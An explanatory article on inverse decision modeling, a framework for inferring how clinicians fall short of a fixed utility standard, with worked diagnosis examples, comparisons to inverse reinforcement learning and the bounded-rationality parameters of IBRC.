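# Inverse Decision Modeling: the framework of Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar for describing imperfect decision-makers

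## What problem was inverse decision modeling meant to solve?

Inverse decision modeling (IDM) is a mathematical framework for describing how a person makes a series of decisions and how those decisions appear to depart from an ideal an investigator set beforehand. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar developed it in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), with medical diagnosis as their main example. IDM uses a record of what someone observed and then did, such as the test results a clinician received and the step the clinician took after each one.

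Suppose a hospital has settled how much a correct diagnosis is worth and how much harm an incorrect one does. A clinician might still appear to fall short of the ideal under those values, perhaps by stopping testing too early or by holding on to a first impression after the results count against it. An investigator uses inverse decision modeling to try to express that shortfall in a few numbers that are easy to interpret.

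### Why description comes before advice

The paper builds on a division of decision analysis into three parts. Normative analysis covers what an ideal decision-maker would do. The usual answer comes from expected utility theory, in which the decision-maker scores each outcome by how good it is, weights the scores by the outcomes' probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest average. Descriptive analysis covers what people actually do, and prescriptive analysis covers how to bring practice closer to the ideal, for instance through clinical guidelines.

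Jarrett and colleagues argue that describing how people make decisions has to come before prescribing how they should, because nobody can correct an imperfection without some account of what it is. For example, two clinicians might both miss early cases of a disease, one because they trust a single negative result too much, and the other because they follow the department's habits despite knowing how unreliable the test is. A leaflet on test accuracy might help the first clinician but would not help the second.

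Improving decisions doesn't always require first describing how people make them. A guideline can state the right action ("repeat the test before ruling the disease out") without explaining why people were getting it wrong, and many do. That works when the right action is easy to state and clinicians comply. The case for describing decisions first is stronger where a guideline already exists and practice still differs from it, since repeating the instruction is then unlikely to help much.

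A forward problem is to work out the best behavior for a given task, while an inverse problem is to infer from behavior a description of whatever produced it. In the 2021 slides *Quantitative Epistemology*, van der Schaar complains that existing solutions to the forward problem take no account of human behavior and that existing solutions to the inverse problem concentrate on imitating it.

### A doctor who can test again or diagnose

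The simulated example in the paper is small enough to work through by hand, and it contains most of the concepts that the framework needs. A patient either has a disease or does not. At each step a doctor can order another test, declare the patient ill, or declare the patient healthy. The patient's true condition is the *state*, and the three options are the *actions*. The *utility function* is the set of numbers that say how good each action is in each state: 10 for a correct diagnosis, −36 for an incorrect one, and −1 for another test, whatever the patient's condition. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, call the same thing a reward function.)

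The decision is difficult only because the doctor can't see the state and has to rely on test results, each of which is right 70% of the time. Problems with a hidden state are called *partially observable*. The best the doctor can do is hold a *belief*, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revise it as results arrive.

Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. In terms of odds, the doctor multiplies the current odds of disease by how much likelier the new result is in an ill patient than in a healthy one. For a positive result that factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33; for a negative result it is 0.3/0.7, which exactly undoes one positive. So a doctor who starts at even odds needs to keep track of only one quantity, the lead *k* of positive results over negative ones:

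probability of disease = 0.7^k / (0.7^k + 0.3^k)

If the doctor thinks the patient has the disease with probability *p*, declaring the patient ill brings 10*p* − 36(1 − *p*) on average, or 46*p* − 36.

| Lead of positive results | Probability of disease | Expected utility of declaring the patient ill now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −13.0 |
| 1 | 70% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 97% | 8.5 |

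A diagnosis breaks even when the doctor is about 78% sure, but another test may still be worthwhile at that point. If later payoffs aren't discounted, the best rule is to keep testing until one result leads the other by three. This takes 6.4 tests on average and leaves the doctor with an average gain of about 0.2 points after deducting points for the tests. Stopping at a lead of two gives an average loss of 0.6 points. Waiting for a lead of four gives an average loss of 0.8 points, because the extra certainty adds fewer points than the extra tests take away.

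This is the normative part of the analysis, and it is easy for a problem this small. The descriptive part begins when a real doctor's records show different behavior, such as a habit of diagnosing at a lead of two.

### Copying an expert and understanding one

Machine-learning researchers already had several ways of learning from such records. In *imitation learning*, the aim is to reproduce the expert's actions. A program trained on the records of the doctor above would also diagnose at a lead of two, and its designers would count that as success. In *apprenticeship learning*, the aim is to match the expert's results. The program may act differently from the expert at some steps, as long as it achieves as much by the expert's own standard.

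The usual way to get that standard is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a utility function and searches for behavior that scores well on it, whereas in IRL the analyst starts from the behavior and looks for a utility function that would make it optimal, or nearly so. This appeals to engineers because, for example, it is much easier to record good drivers than to write down what good driving consists of. A utility function inferred from the recordings can then guide a machine in situations that none of the drivers met.

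IRL may lead to quite the wrong conclusion about the doctor who stops at a lead of two. The analyst keeps the value of a correct diagnosis at 10 and the cost of a test at 1, and finds that this habit is the best possible one for any wrong-diagnosis penalty between about 7 and 26 points. The hospital sets the penalty at 36, so the analyst concludes that the doctor minds mistakes less than the hospital does.

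That may be right, but a colleague's records could show the same rule for a different reason. Suppose the colleague accepts the hospital's penalty in full but believes that the tests are right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Once positive results outnumber negative ones by two, the colleague is 97% sure of the disease, although the evidence supports only 84%. Given that mistaken confidence, stopping at two is sensible. An analyst who assumed that both doctors had correct beliefs would infer the same utility function for both.

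Someone who wants to help these two doctors needs to know the difference between them, because one disagrees with the hospital about what is important and the other is misinformed about a test. The difference hardly matters for building a machine that acts like them.

Jarrett and colleagues' main complaint about earlier work is that a utility function recovered by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is good for copying behavior but doesn't show whether a person is inflexible, overconfident or slow to revise a belief. The complaint applies best to the plain form of IRL. In a comparison chart in her slides, van der Schaar credits several earlier variants with handling mistaken views of how the environment works, or uncertainty about it. The chart marks only inverse decision modeling as covering all nine listed features, which Jarrett and colleagues chose themselves.

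The colleague with too much faith in the test is an example of *bounded rationality*, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. A boundedly rational person pursues a goal with limited knowledge and a limited capacity to process information. The colleague misjudges the test because of limited knowledge. A busy doctor may fall back on routine because working out the best action for every possible belief takes effort, and a doctor who has settled on an opinion may give too little weight to the next result. These people aren't irrational in the everyday sense, but their errors are a problem for an analyst who assumes near-optimal behavior. That assumption usually allows for occasional random slips, while these errors are systematic and tend to push decisions in one direction. If the model doesn't account for them, they distort the estimate of the utility function.

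Jarrett and colleagues instead propose that the investigator fix the utility function at what it ought to be and use the records to estimate how the decision-maker departs from pursuing it ideally. In their worked example, they estimate three quantities, which they call flexibility, optimism and adaptivity. The framework still includes IRL as the case in which the investigator estimates the utility function instead.

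Fixing the utility function determines how the analyst interprets the records, but it adds no evidence about the doctor's mind. If the doctor's own penalty differs from the hospital's penalty of 36, an analyst who assumes the hospital's figure will mistake different priorities for overconfidence. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar accept a version of this point. They say the estimates describe a person who behaves *as if* limited in a certain way, and they do not claim to have found the mental mechanism. This may be acceptable for an audit, since a hospital is entitled to judge practice by its own standard, but it is a weaker basis for telling a particular clinician what is wrong with their thinking.

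### The paper and the programme around it

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar presented the work as an oral paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021. It appears on pages 4755 to 4771 of volume 139 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, and they also posted it to the preprint server arXiv in October 2023. Hüyük's released code reproduces the main experiments, both the simulated diagnosis problem and a study of real records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Repeating the study of real records requires separate access to the ADNI data.

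Van der Schaar, who leads a machine-learning group at the University of Cambridge, presented the paper as part of a larger programme called "quantitative epistemology". The abstract of her talk that July, in the van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2021 IMLH workshop keynote* (2021), defines it as a branch of machine learning for understanding how people make decisions and helping them decide better. The group wanted to model how people acquire information, what they attend to, how they represent beliefs and act on them, and how all this changes as they learn. It hoped to use these models to build decision support that would show people information relevant to the action they were considering, along with the alternatives and their likely outcomes.

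In her slides, van der Schaar puts optimal control, reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning under the heading of replacing or guiding humans, IDM under understanding them, and quantitative epistemology as a whole under partnering with and empowering them. The slides also show the cycle in which she expected IDM to be useful. Researchers analyze clinicians' records and find, for example, that clinicians seem too pessimistic about a group of patients. They form a hypothesis about the reason and turn it into advice, such as a guideline. The clinicians change what they do, and the analysis starts again on the new records. This cycle extends the paper's argument about description and advice into a research agenda, but its later steps go well beyond the paper's experiments. Researchers can show that a model fits past decisions using only the records, but they would need a trial with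 clinicians to show that advice based on it improves new decisions.

The aim of supporting people instead of replacing them has lasted better than the name "quantitative epistemology". The van der Schaar Lab was still using the name in the title of a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in January 2023 (*Bridging Machine Learning and Behaviour Models Talk*, 2023). By August 2026 the lab's home page listed "ML for human empowerment" and inverse reinforcement learning among its approaches but did not mention quantitative epistemology. The lab's undated page *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*, still online that month, lists inverse decision modelling as one way for models to learn about the people they work with.

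The group's emphasis has moved to AI agents, which it calls Genies. In the van der Schaar Lab's *AI Agents*, another undated post, van der Schaar and her co-authors describe the agents' purpose as "not replacement but human empowerment", which is close to the wording of 2021. But the agents are meant to help people learn, reason and make discoveries, and measuring how a person's own decisions fall short is no longer central to the plan. The van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2026* (2026) lists five research frontiers (medicine, bioscience, causality, agents and the evaluation of language models). Neither quantitative epistemology nor IDM is among them, although the post says the five do not cover everything the group does.

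## How does the framework describe behavior, and where does inverse reinforcement learning fit in it?

Inverse decision modeling (IDM) is built on five definitions, none of which contains a theory of human error. Jarrett and colleagues use them to specify what an investigator must supply before a statement like "this doctor is overconfident" has an exact meaning. The investigator needs a model that can generate behavior and must decide which parts of it to hold fixed.

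### From records to a model

Definition 1 concerns behavior. In the diagnosis example, a test result is an observation *x*, and ordering a test or declaring a diagnosis is an action *u*. A trajectory is one complete record of what the doctor saw and did, (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …). A behavior φ is a probability distribution over trajectories:

φ ∈ Φ = Δ(H)

Here H is the set of all possible trajectories and Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions over them. A trajectory doesn't include the patient's true condition or the doctor's belief, because the investigator sees neither. So two doctors who would produce the same distribution over trajectories have the same behavior, even if they think differently.

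Definition 2 introduces the *planner*, a mapping from a problem and a set of parameters to the behavior they produce:

F : Ψ × Θ → Φ

The problem setting ψ lists the possible states, observations and actions. The parameters θ can include a utility function, the doctor's belief about the test's accuracy, or anything else that shapes behavior. The earlier hand calculation was a small planner. With a penalty of 36, the doctor tests until one result leads by three if the assumed accuracy is 70%, but stops at a lead of two if it is 85%. The planner F usually finds the policies that maximize some objective, and the definition then requires a single best solution so that F determines one behavior.

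Definition 3 runs in the other direction. The investigator splits the parameters into a normative part, whose values the investigator fixes, and a descriptive part, whose values the investigator wants to learn. An *inverse planner* maps observed behavior and the fixed values to the unknown ones:

G : Φ × Θ_norm → Θ_desc

G is typically a search for the descriptive values whose simulated behavior most closely matches the recorded behavior. The term "normative" is slightly misleading because it covers everything the investigator holds fixed, including things that aren't ideals, such as a discount rate.

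Definitions 4 and 5 put the two mappings together. Once the investigator has fixed the normative parameters, F can produce only some behaviors. Applying G and then F takes any observed behavior to one of these:

proj(φ) = F(G(φ))

Jarrett and colleagues call this composition, F∘G, a *projection* (Definition 4) and its result for the observed behavior the *inverse decision model* (Definition 5). Formally, the model is the imitating behavior that F generates from the inferred parameters.

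### When the word "projection" is earned

In mathematics, applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, so F∘G must leave unchanged any behavior the planner can already produce.

Suppose the planner has one descriptive parameter, the lead at which the doctor stops, and a real doctor declares illness at a lead of two but health only at a lead of three. No single value reproduces this behavior, so the investigator has to choose two or three, and the model loses the doctor's asymmetry. Projections lose information in this way, but they must still assign a value of two to a doctor who stops at two in both directions. Otherwise the investigator would report a distortion in someone the model could have described perfectly.

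Definition 4 doesn't require this condition. The condition holds when G minimizes a distance that is zero only between identical behaviors, but it can fail when G also optimizes for something else, such as keeping parameters close to a default value.

Even a true projection guarantees only the behavior, while the investigator wants the descriptive parameters. Two different settings of those parameters may produce exactly the same records, in which case the imitation is right under both and the records can't show which setting is correct. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how far various inverse problems are identifiable, meaning whether the data could even in principle single out one set of values. For ambiguous cases they recommend Bayesian inference, which yields a spread of plausible values and so at least makes the ambiguity visible.

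### Misreading the evidence and misusing it

The framework describes a decision-maker using two policies. A *recognition policy* ρ(z′ | z, u, x′) takes the old belief *z*, the last action *u* and the new observation *x′* to a new belief *z′*. A *decision policy* π(u | z) takes the belief to an action. Specifying the recognition policy separately matters when the investigator allows it to be wrong. Most work on planning doesn't need to do this, because if the state is visible there is nothing to recognize, and if it is hidden the best recognition policy is Bayes' rule.

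This distinguishes the two doctors from the earlier example, who both diagnose at a lead of two. The doctor who overrates the test errs in recognition, while the doctor who minds mistakes less has a low threshold for action. A model with only a decision policy cannot represent this difference.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues tested this in a simulation in *Explaining by Imitating* (2023), which they first presented in 2021, before the IDM paper. Their simulated doctor wrongly believed that a test missed fewer cases of disease than it did, and tended to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. Their method, Interpole, estimated the doctor's beliefs and decision rule together, and correctly found that the doctor wanted about 90% confidence before stopping. A rival method first estimated the test's real accuracy and then assumed the doctor knew it. It reproduced the early stopping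 too, but put the threshold at about 70%, which would make a cautious but misinformed doctor look hasty.

### What each method fixes and what it infers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the special case of the framework in which the utility function is the only descriptive parameter. The investigator fixes the other parameters, normally by assuming that the agent understands the environment correctly and plans optimally or nearly optimally. G then returns the utility function that best accounts for the records. Jarrett and colleagues note that almost all earlier studies fit this pattern or assume that the agent can see the true state.

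Moving the utility function to the normative side changes the question from what the doctor wants to how the doctor falls short of the ideal. The mathematics of fitting hardly changes, but every departure from the ideal now counts as a limitation of the doctor, because the model no longer allows for unusual preferences.

Behavioral cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, needs no utility function. The planner is a decision rule, often a neural network, whose weights are the descriptive parameters. G is ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts the weights until the network predicts the recorded actions. When the state is hidden, the network can keep a memory of past observations, which serves as the belief. This memory is hard to interpret, so the method explains very little about the behavior even though it fits the framework.

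*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) stayed closer to IRL. Its decision-maker chooses which tests to run and when to stop, under a deadline that may arrive at any moment, such as a complication of the disease. The risk of the deadline depends on the disease and on the test, so a more informative test may also be more dangerous. The investigator fixes the accuracy of each test and the risks, and assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule. The investigator then infers from the records how heavily the decision-maker weighs a wrong diagnosis, a missed deadline and the cost of testing. The investigator can also infer how noisy the choices are, and compare an optimal strategy with simpler ones, such as looking only one step ahead.

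Interpole assumes much less about goals. The investigator supplies a list of states that clinicians would recognize, and infers the doctor's own model of how patients change and what test results mean. For the decision policy, each action *a* has a point μₐ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose point is nearest to the current belief *b*:

π(a | b) ∝ exp(−c‖b − μₐ‖²)

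A larger *c* makes the choice more predictable. The points divide the space of beliefs into one region for each action, and a clinician can inspect these regions directly. When Hüyük and colleagues showed nine clinicians from four countries both the regions and a utility function, seven preferred the regions. The survey was small, but its result fits the group's complaint that a utility function reveals little about particular decisions.

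Interpole also fits some of the framework's slots only loosely. Its fitting procedure scores parameters on how well they predict both the doctor's actions and the test results. Including the test results pulls the doctor's inferred beliefs some way towards the truth about the environment, so F∘G is not guaranteed to return a producible behavior unchanged.

| Method | What the investigator fixes | What the investigator infers | How beliefs form |
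|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | The form of the decision rule | The rule's parameters, such as network weights | No explicit beliefs |
| Standard IRL | Knowledge of the environment; optimal or near-optimal planning | The utility function | Direct sight of the state, or correct updating |
| Inverse active sensing | Test accuracies, deadline risks | Weights on accuracy, speed and cost; noise; type of strategy | Correct updating |
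| Interpole | The list of states; the form of the two policies | The doctor's own model of the environment; action regions; noise | Bayes' rule applied to a possibly wrong model |
| Inverse bounded rational control (IBRC) | The utility function; a neutral view of the environment | Flexibility, optimism, adaptivity | Possibly biased updating |

IBRC, in the last row, is the authors' own worked example.

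### A known theorem in new notation

Jarrett and colleagues demonstrate their common vocabulary by restating a well-known theorem about imitation from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). To imitate an expert through IRL, a programmer first infers a cost function (a utility function with the sign reversed) and then runs reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well on it. Many IRL algorithms also run reinforcement learning repeatedly while searching for the cost function, which takes a lot of computation. Ho and Ermon asked what policy this process produces and whether a programmer could find that policy directly.

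Their answer uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Write m_π for the occupancy measure of a policy π and m_E for the expert's. For the maximum-entropy form of IRL, which favors policies that are as random as the task allows, the final policy is the one that minimizes

ψ*(m_π − m_E) − H(π)

The first term penalizes the policy for differing from the expert. The penalty's shape depends on ψ, the rule the programmer uses to discourage implausible cost functions. The second term, H, is the policy's entropy, or randomness. So the programmer can skip the cost function and train a policy to visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert. Ho and Ermon's algorithm (GAIL) does this with a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.

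Proposition 6 of the IDM paper expresses this as an equality between two compositions F∘G, each with its own planner F and inverse planner G. In the first, F is a maximum-entropy planner and G searches for a utility function. In the second, F is a neural-network policy and G matches distributions.

The restatement is compact, and it shows more clearly than the original that two methods can infer completely different parameters and still arrive at the same imitation. But it adds no new theorem, and Jarrett and colleagues label it a recasting of Ho and Ermon and give no separate proof. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, still describes the result in the original terms, as matching occupancy measures with an entropy term.

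The proposition also uses the word "projection" too loosely. Ho and Ermon prove that when ψ is constant, the final policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With other choices of ψ, the entropy term can pull the policy away from the expert. Suppose an expert choosing once between two actions picks the first 90% of the time, and the mismatch penalty is five times the squared difference in that probability. The policy that minimizes the total (with entropy in natural logarithms) picks the first action about 78% of the time. If the procedure is repeated with that policy as the expert, the probability falls to about 69%. The composition doesn't return the 90% behavior, even though a maximum-entropy planner can produce it exactly, given the right costs. The two compositions in Proposition 6 can therefore equal each other without either being a projection.

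The framework unifies earlier methods mainly by giving them a common language, which is most useful for showing which combinations nobody has tried. It shows that nearly every earlier method infers only a utility function, which makes it natural to fix that function and infer something else. The paper's new mathematical results concern IBRC, the particular planner it introduces to do this, and don't follow from the five definitions.

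### Why the records cannot settle it

The definitions require the investigator to fix something, and a theorem supports this requirement. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows a person's policy in every situation and wants to separate it into a utility function and a planner. They proved that every utility function is compatible with the policy. The one-line proof pairs any utility function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy.

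A less trivial and more troubling case involves the earlier doctor who has seen three more positive results than negative ones. Under the hospital's utility function, declaring the patient ill is worth 6.6 points on average and declaring the patient healthy is worth −32.6. A rational doctor picks the action with the higher expected score and declares illness. An anti-rational doctor picks the action with the *lowest* expected score. Suppose this doctor's utility function is the exact reverse of the hospital's, so that a wrong diagnosis is worth 36 and a correct one −10. Declaring illness is then worth −6.6 on average and declaring health 32.6, so this doctor also declares illness. The two doctors make the same decision for every patient, although the first wants to help and the second wants to do harm but always picks the action that serves that aim worst.

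People dismiss the second doctor at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't justify doing so. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the utility function. Turning the first doctor into the second takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length. Some of the shortest descriptions are also absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy. A realistic account is probably longer, because it would have to spell out human biases in detail (how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's judgment of a price, for example). Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, and their results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, but the argument about the minus signs is hard to dispute. They conclude that an observer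 needs "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply.

### Does calling it a specification help?

Jarrett and colleagues accept the impossibility result. They argue that the investigator has to assume something, but can assume less than the perfect rationality that much of IRL assumes. Fixing the utility function is enough to exclude the anti-rational doctor. In their example, according to the paper's equations, reversing the sign of the utility function and of all three estimated parameters leaves behavior unchanged, so the records cannot rule out the reversed version. The investigator rules it out by committing to the hospital's utility function.

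Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar defend the "as if" reading of their estimates by arguing that their modeling choices are "active specifications" rather than assumptions about the person. Jarrett and van der Schaar made the same defense in 2020, when they imposed Bayesian updating on their decision-maker, though they granted that real people most likely don't reason that way.

The defense works for the narrow claim that, given a particular planner and utility function, the closest imitation has certain parameter values. That claim can be true whatever happens in the clinician's head. Jarrett and colleagues also ask investigators to check that the imitation predicts actions about as well as a black-box model does, which guards against specifications that distort the behavior badly. But this check can't distinguish between two specifications that fit equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann's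 theorem is about those cases.

The group's own work sets a higher standard than the defense does. In the simulation with the misinformed doctor, the rival method's 70% threshold reproduced the tendency to stop after two negative results. That would be a reasonable answer if an as-if description only had to imitate behavior. Hüyük and colleagues rightly call it incorrect, because they built the doctor with a threshold of 90%. But their judgment makes sense only if there is a fact about how the doctor reasons that a description can get wrong, and outside a simulation nobody can check a description against that fact.

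Giving advice also requires this stronger kind of truth. Suppose the hospital shows good evidence of the test's true accuracy to both doctors who stop at a lead of two, the one who minds mistakes less and the one who overrates the test. The doctor who overrated the test should start waiting for a lead of three, while the other should carry on as before. Past records may fit both explanations equally well, so to find out which applies, the hospital has to change what the doctors know and see what they do next.

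## How does it turn bounded rationality into numbers that can be learned?

Inverse bounded rational control (IBRC) describes a doctor's shortfall from the ideal with three numbers. Each number is a penalty, in points of utility, for departing from a default. When the penalty is low, the doctor departs from the default whenever that seems worthwhile, and raising it keeps the doctor closer to the default. The three defaults are a habitual mix of actions, a neutral view of how the world works (including how accurate the tests are), and a standard pattern of changes in belief.

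### Putting a price on departures

The model measures the size of a departure with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares a probability distribution *p* with a default distribution *q*:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as *p* puts more weight on outcomes that *q* makes unlikely. Suppose a doctor by default orders a test, declares illness and declares health equally often. If the doctor always orders a test instead, the divergence is log 3, or about 1.1.

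Jarrett and colleagues have the agent maximize its expected utility while keeping three of these divergences, on average, below set limits:

- *Decision complexity*, D(π(·|z) ‖ π̃), is the distance between the agent's decision policy π and a default mix of actions π̃.
- *Specification complexity*, D(σ(·|z, u) ‖ σ̃), concerns the agent's view of the world. A candidate model of the world says how patients' conditions change and how accurate the tests are. The agent spreads its confidence σ over these candidates, and σ̃ is the spread that a neutral observer would have.
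- *Recognition complexity*, D(ϱ(·|z, u) ‖ ϱ̃), compares the beliefs the agent might hold after the next result with a default distribution over beliefs, ϱ̃. It measures how much surprise the agent should expect.

Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimizing under limits, turn the three limits into the prices α, β and η. At each step the agent then receives

υ(s, u) − α log(π/π̃) − β log(σ/σ̃) − η log(ϱ/ϱ̃)

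where υ is the utility function. For the doctor who always tests, a price of α = 0.5 makes the habit cost about 0.55 points per step. At α = 10 it costs 11 points, which is more than a correct diagnosis earns.

The value of α has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the corresponding parameter as an exchange rate between units of information and units of utility. If every utility and all three parameters were ten times larger, the doctor would behave the same way. Investigators therefore need to put the utilities of two tasks on a common scale before comparing α between them.

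*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) had already combined the first two terms, a penalty on actions and a penalty on models of the world, for problems in which the agent can see the true state. (Its α and β are the inverses of the ones here.) IBRC extends this to hidden states and adds the penalty on surprise.

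### Flexibility

Suppose each action *u* has a value v(u), and the agent wants the probabilities *p* that give the highest average value after paying α times the divergence from *q*. A little algebra shows that the total equals

α log Z − α D(p ‖ p*), where p*(u) = q(u) exp(v(u)/α) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities p* sum to one. Only the second term depends on *p*. When α is positive, the agent does best by making that term zero, which means choosing *p* = *p**. Applied to the doctor, this gives the decision policy

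π(u | z) ∝ π̃(u) exp(Q(z, u)/α)

*Q*(*z*, *u*) is the value of taking action *u* at belief *z* and then acting as the model predicts. It includes future information costs as well as future utility, so the agent takes its own limitations into account when it plans.

With two actions whose values differ by one point and a uniform default, the agent picks the better action 88% of the time at α = 0.5 and 52% of the time at α = 10. In the more realistic diagnosis task, a perfectly rational doctor who has seen two more positive results than negative ones would expect 3.2 points from testing again, 2.9 from declaring the patient ill and −28.9 from declaring the patient healthy. These values discount later payoffs by 5% per step, as Jarrett and colleagues do. The last three columns below apply the formula to them, ignoring α's effect on the values themselves.

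| α | Picks the better of two actions one point apart | Tests again | Declares ill | Declares healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 48% | 2% |

Even at α = 10, the doctor rarely makes the disastrous choice. The doctor mostly errs when choosing between options that are almost equally good, which is a more believable account of human error than one where mistakes are equally likely whatever the stakes.

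Jarrett and colleagues call 1/α *flexibility* and suggest clinical guidelines as one possible default. With that default, an inflexible doctor is one who sticks to protocol. Their experiments use a uniform default, though, so an inflexible agent acts almost at random. They also link 1/α to what psychologists call behavioral consistency, and that term fits the experiments better. Their default π̃ doesn't depend on the agent's belief, so it can represent "order a test 60% of the time" but not "diagnose after three positive results", and most real guidelines are like the latter. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' version, the default can vary with the state.

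### Optimism

The same argument gives the agent's confidence in each candidate model *m* of the world:

σ(m | z, u) ∝ σ̃(m) exp(K(z, u, m)/β)

K(z, u, m) is what the agent expects from the next belief onward if *m* is true. It equals the discounted value of that next belief, minus the cost of surprise. To get Q, the agent adds the immediate utility of the action to a summary of K across all the candidates:

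Q(z, u) = E[υ(s, u)] + β log E[exp(K(z, u, m)/β)]

The second average uses the neutral weights σ̃. When β is very large, the summary is the ordinary average of K. As a positive β shrinks toward zero, the summary moves toward the best case.

Suppose two candidates are equally plausible beforehand, and the future is worth one point more under the first. Jarrett and colleagues' optimistic agent, with β = 1.25, gives the first candidate 69% of its confidence. Their neutral agent, with β = 1,000, splits its confidence almost evenly, and their pessimistic agent, with β = −0.75, gives the first candidate only 21%.

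An optimistic doctor in this model doesn't assume that the patient is well. The doctor overrates the test, because a more accurate test makes a correct diagnosis likelier and so makes the future look better. The effect on beliefs is easy to see in a simplified version where the doctor settles on a single accuracy:

| Accuracy the doctor assumes | After one positive | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
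| 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 70% (true) | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

After two positive results, the doctor who assumes 80% is as sure of the disease as a neutral doctor is after three. In the full model, the agent spreads its confidence over many candidate figures, which vary around the true one in steps of ten percentage points, and it can weight them differently depending on its current belief. It then averages the updates that Bayes' rule would give under each candidate.

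The idea of a limited capacity doesn't fit this quantity well. A tight limit on actions makes the agent worse, because it can't depart from its default even when it should, whereas a tight limit on σ makes the agent better, because it has to stay with neutral knowledge. The agent would like to believe its tests are accurate, and β sets the penalty for this wishful thinking.

Pessimism needs a further assumption, because limiting an agent that maximizes something can't produce a negative β. The assumption is that when β is negative, the agent chooses the weights that make its prospects look worst. The formula for σ stays the same.

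Departing from neutral knowledge can be reasonable. Grau-Moya and colleagues present pessimism as a sensible precaution for an agent whose model may be wrong, and optimism as a way to encourage exploration. For example, a clinician may have good reason to trust a test less than its published figures suggest if those figures come from a different group of patients, but IBRC would still record this as pessimism.

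### Adaptivity

The third parameter, η, works differently because it has no policy of its own. Given a candidate model of the world, the agent always updates its belief by Bayes' rule. η enters only through K, where it penalizes surprising changes of belief. An agent with a high η interprets each test correctly but prefers to avoid such changes. Since a diagnosis ends the process, this agent tends to diagnose sooner.

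Even a small penalty for surprise can change when it is best to stop testing. If it added a fixed number of points to the penalty for every test, and later rewards weren't discounted, any addition between about 0.3 and 1.7 points would make it best to stop at a lead of two instead of three. An agent who dislikes surprise therefore behaves much like one with a larger penalty for each test. Investigators using IBRC can tell the two apart only because they fix the test penalty at one point.

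Jarrett and colleagues call 1/η *adaptivity* and connect it with base-rate neglect and confirmation bias, though both labels are loose. Confirmation bias usually includes misreading evidence as support for what one already believes, which this agent never does. A doctor who gives too little weight to new results would appear in IBRC as pessimistic about the test, with a negative β.

| Learned quantity | Near zero | Very large and positive | Negative |
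|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, 1/α | Follows the default mix of actions | Always takes the best action | Prefers worse actions |
| Optimism, 1/β | Keeps neutral knowledge | Considers only the best case | Leans toward the worst case |
| Adaptivity, 1/η | Avoids surprise at any cost (or, approaching zero from below, seeks it at any cost) | Changes of belief cost nothing | Seeks surprise |

Several familiar agents are special cases. For example, a maximum-entropy agent has a uniform default for actions, neutral knowledge, unrestricted changes of belief and intermediate flexibility.

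### From records to estimates

To predict behavior from the three prices, the investigator first has to find the value V(z) of holding each belief. V depends on Q, which depends on K, which depends on V at the next belief:

V(z) = α log E[exp(Q(z, u)/α)]

where the average is over the default mix of actions. The investigator starts with any guess for V and applies the equations repeatedly until the values stop changing. Jarrett and colleagues prove that they settle on a unique solution. The two policies then follow from the formulas above.

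Fitting runs this calculation many times. For each trial setting of α, β and η, the investigator solves for the policies and replays every patient's record through the recognition policy, which gives the belief zₜ that the doctor would have held at each step. The score for the setting is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

Σ log π(uₜ | zₜ)

The best single estimate is the setting with the highest score, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. The score measures only how well a setting predicts the actions. Test results shape the beliefs, but predicting them doesn't raise the score, whereas Interpole's fitting procedure scored predictions of both actions and test results.

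Jarrett and colleagues instead used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves at random through the possible settings and spends more time on those that better fit the records and any prior expectations. This produces a posterior distribution over the settings.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar tested the procedure on 1,000 trajectories from simulated doctors in the diagnosis task. Half of the patients were ill, and the utilities and true test accuracy matched the hand-worked example. The doctors didn't know the true accuracy and started from the neutral spread of candidate values around it.

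The procedure recovered α for three agents whose true values were 0.00001, 0.5 and 10. The plausible values lay between 0.4 and 0.6 for the second agent and between 9 and 11 for the third. The first agent's α was harder to estimate precisely, but this matters less because an agent with any α below about 0.001 almost always takes the best action.

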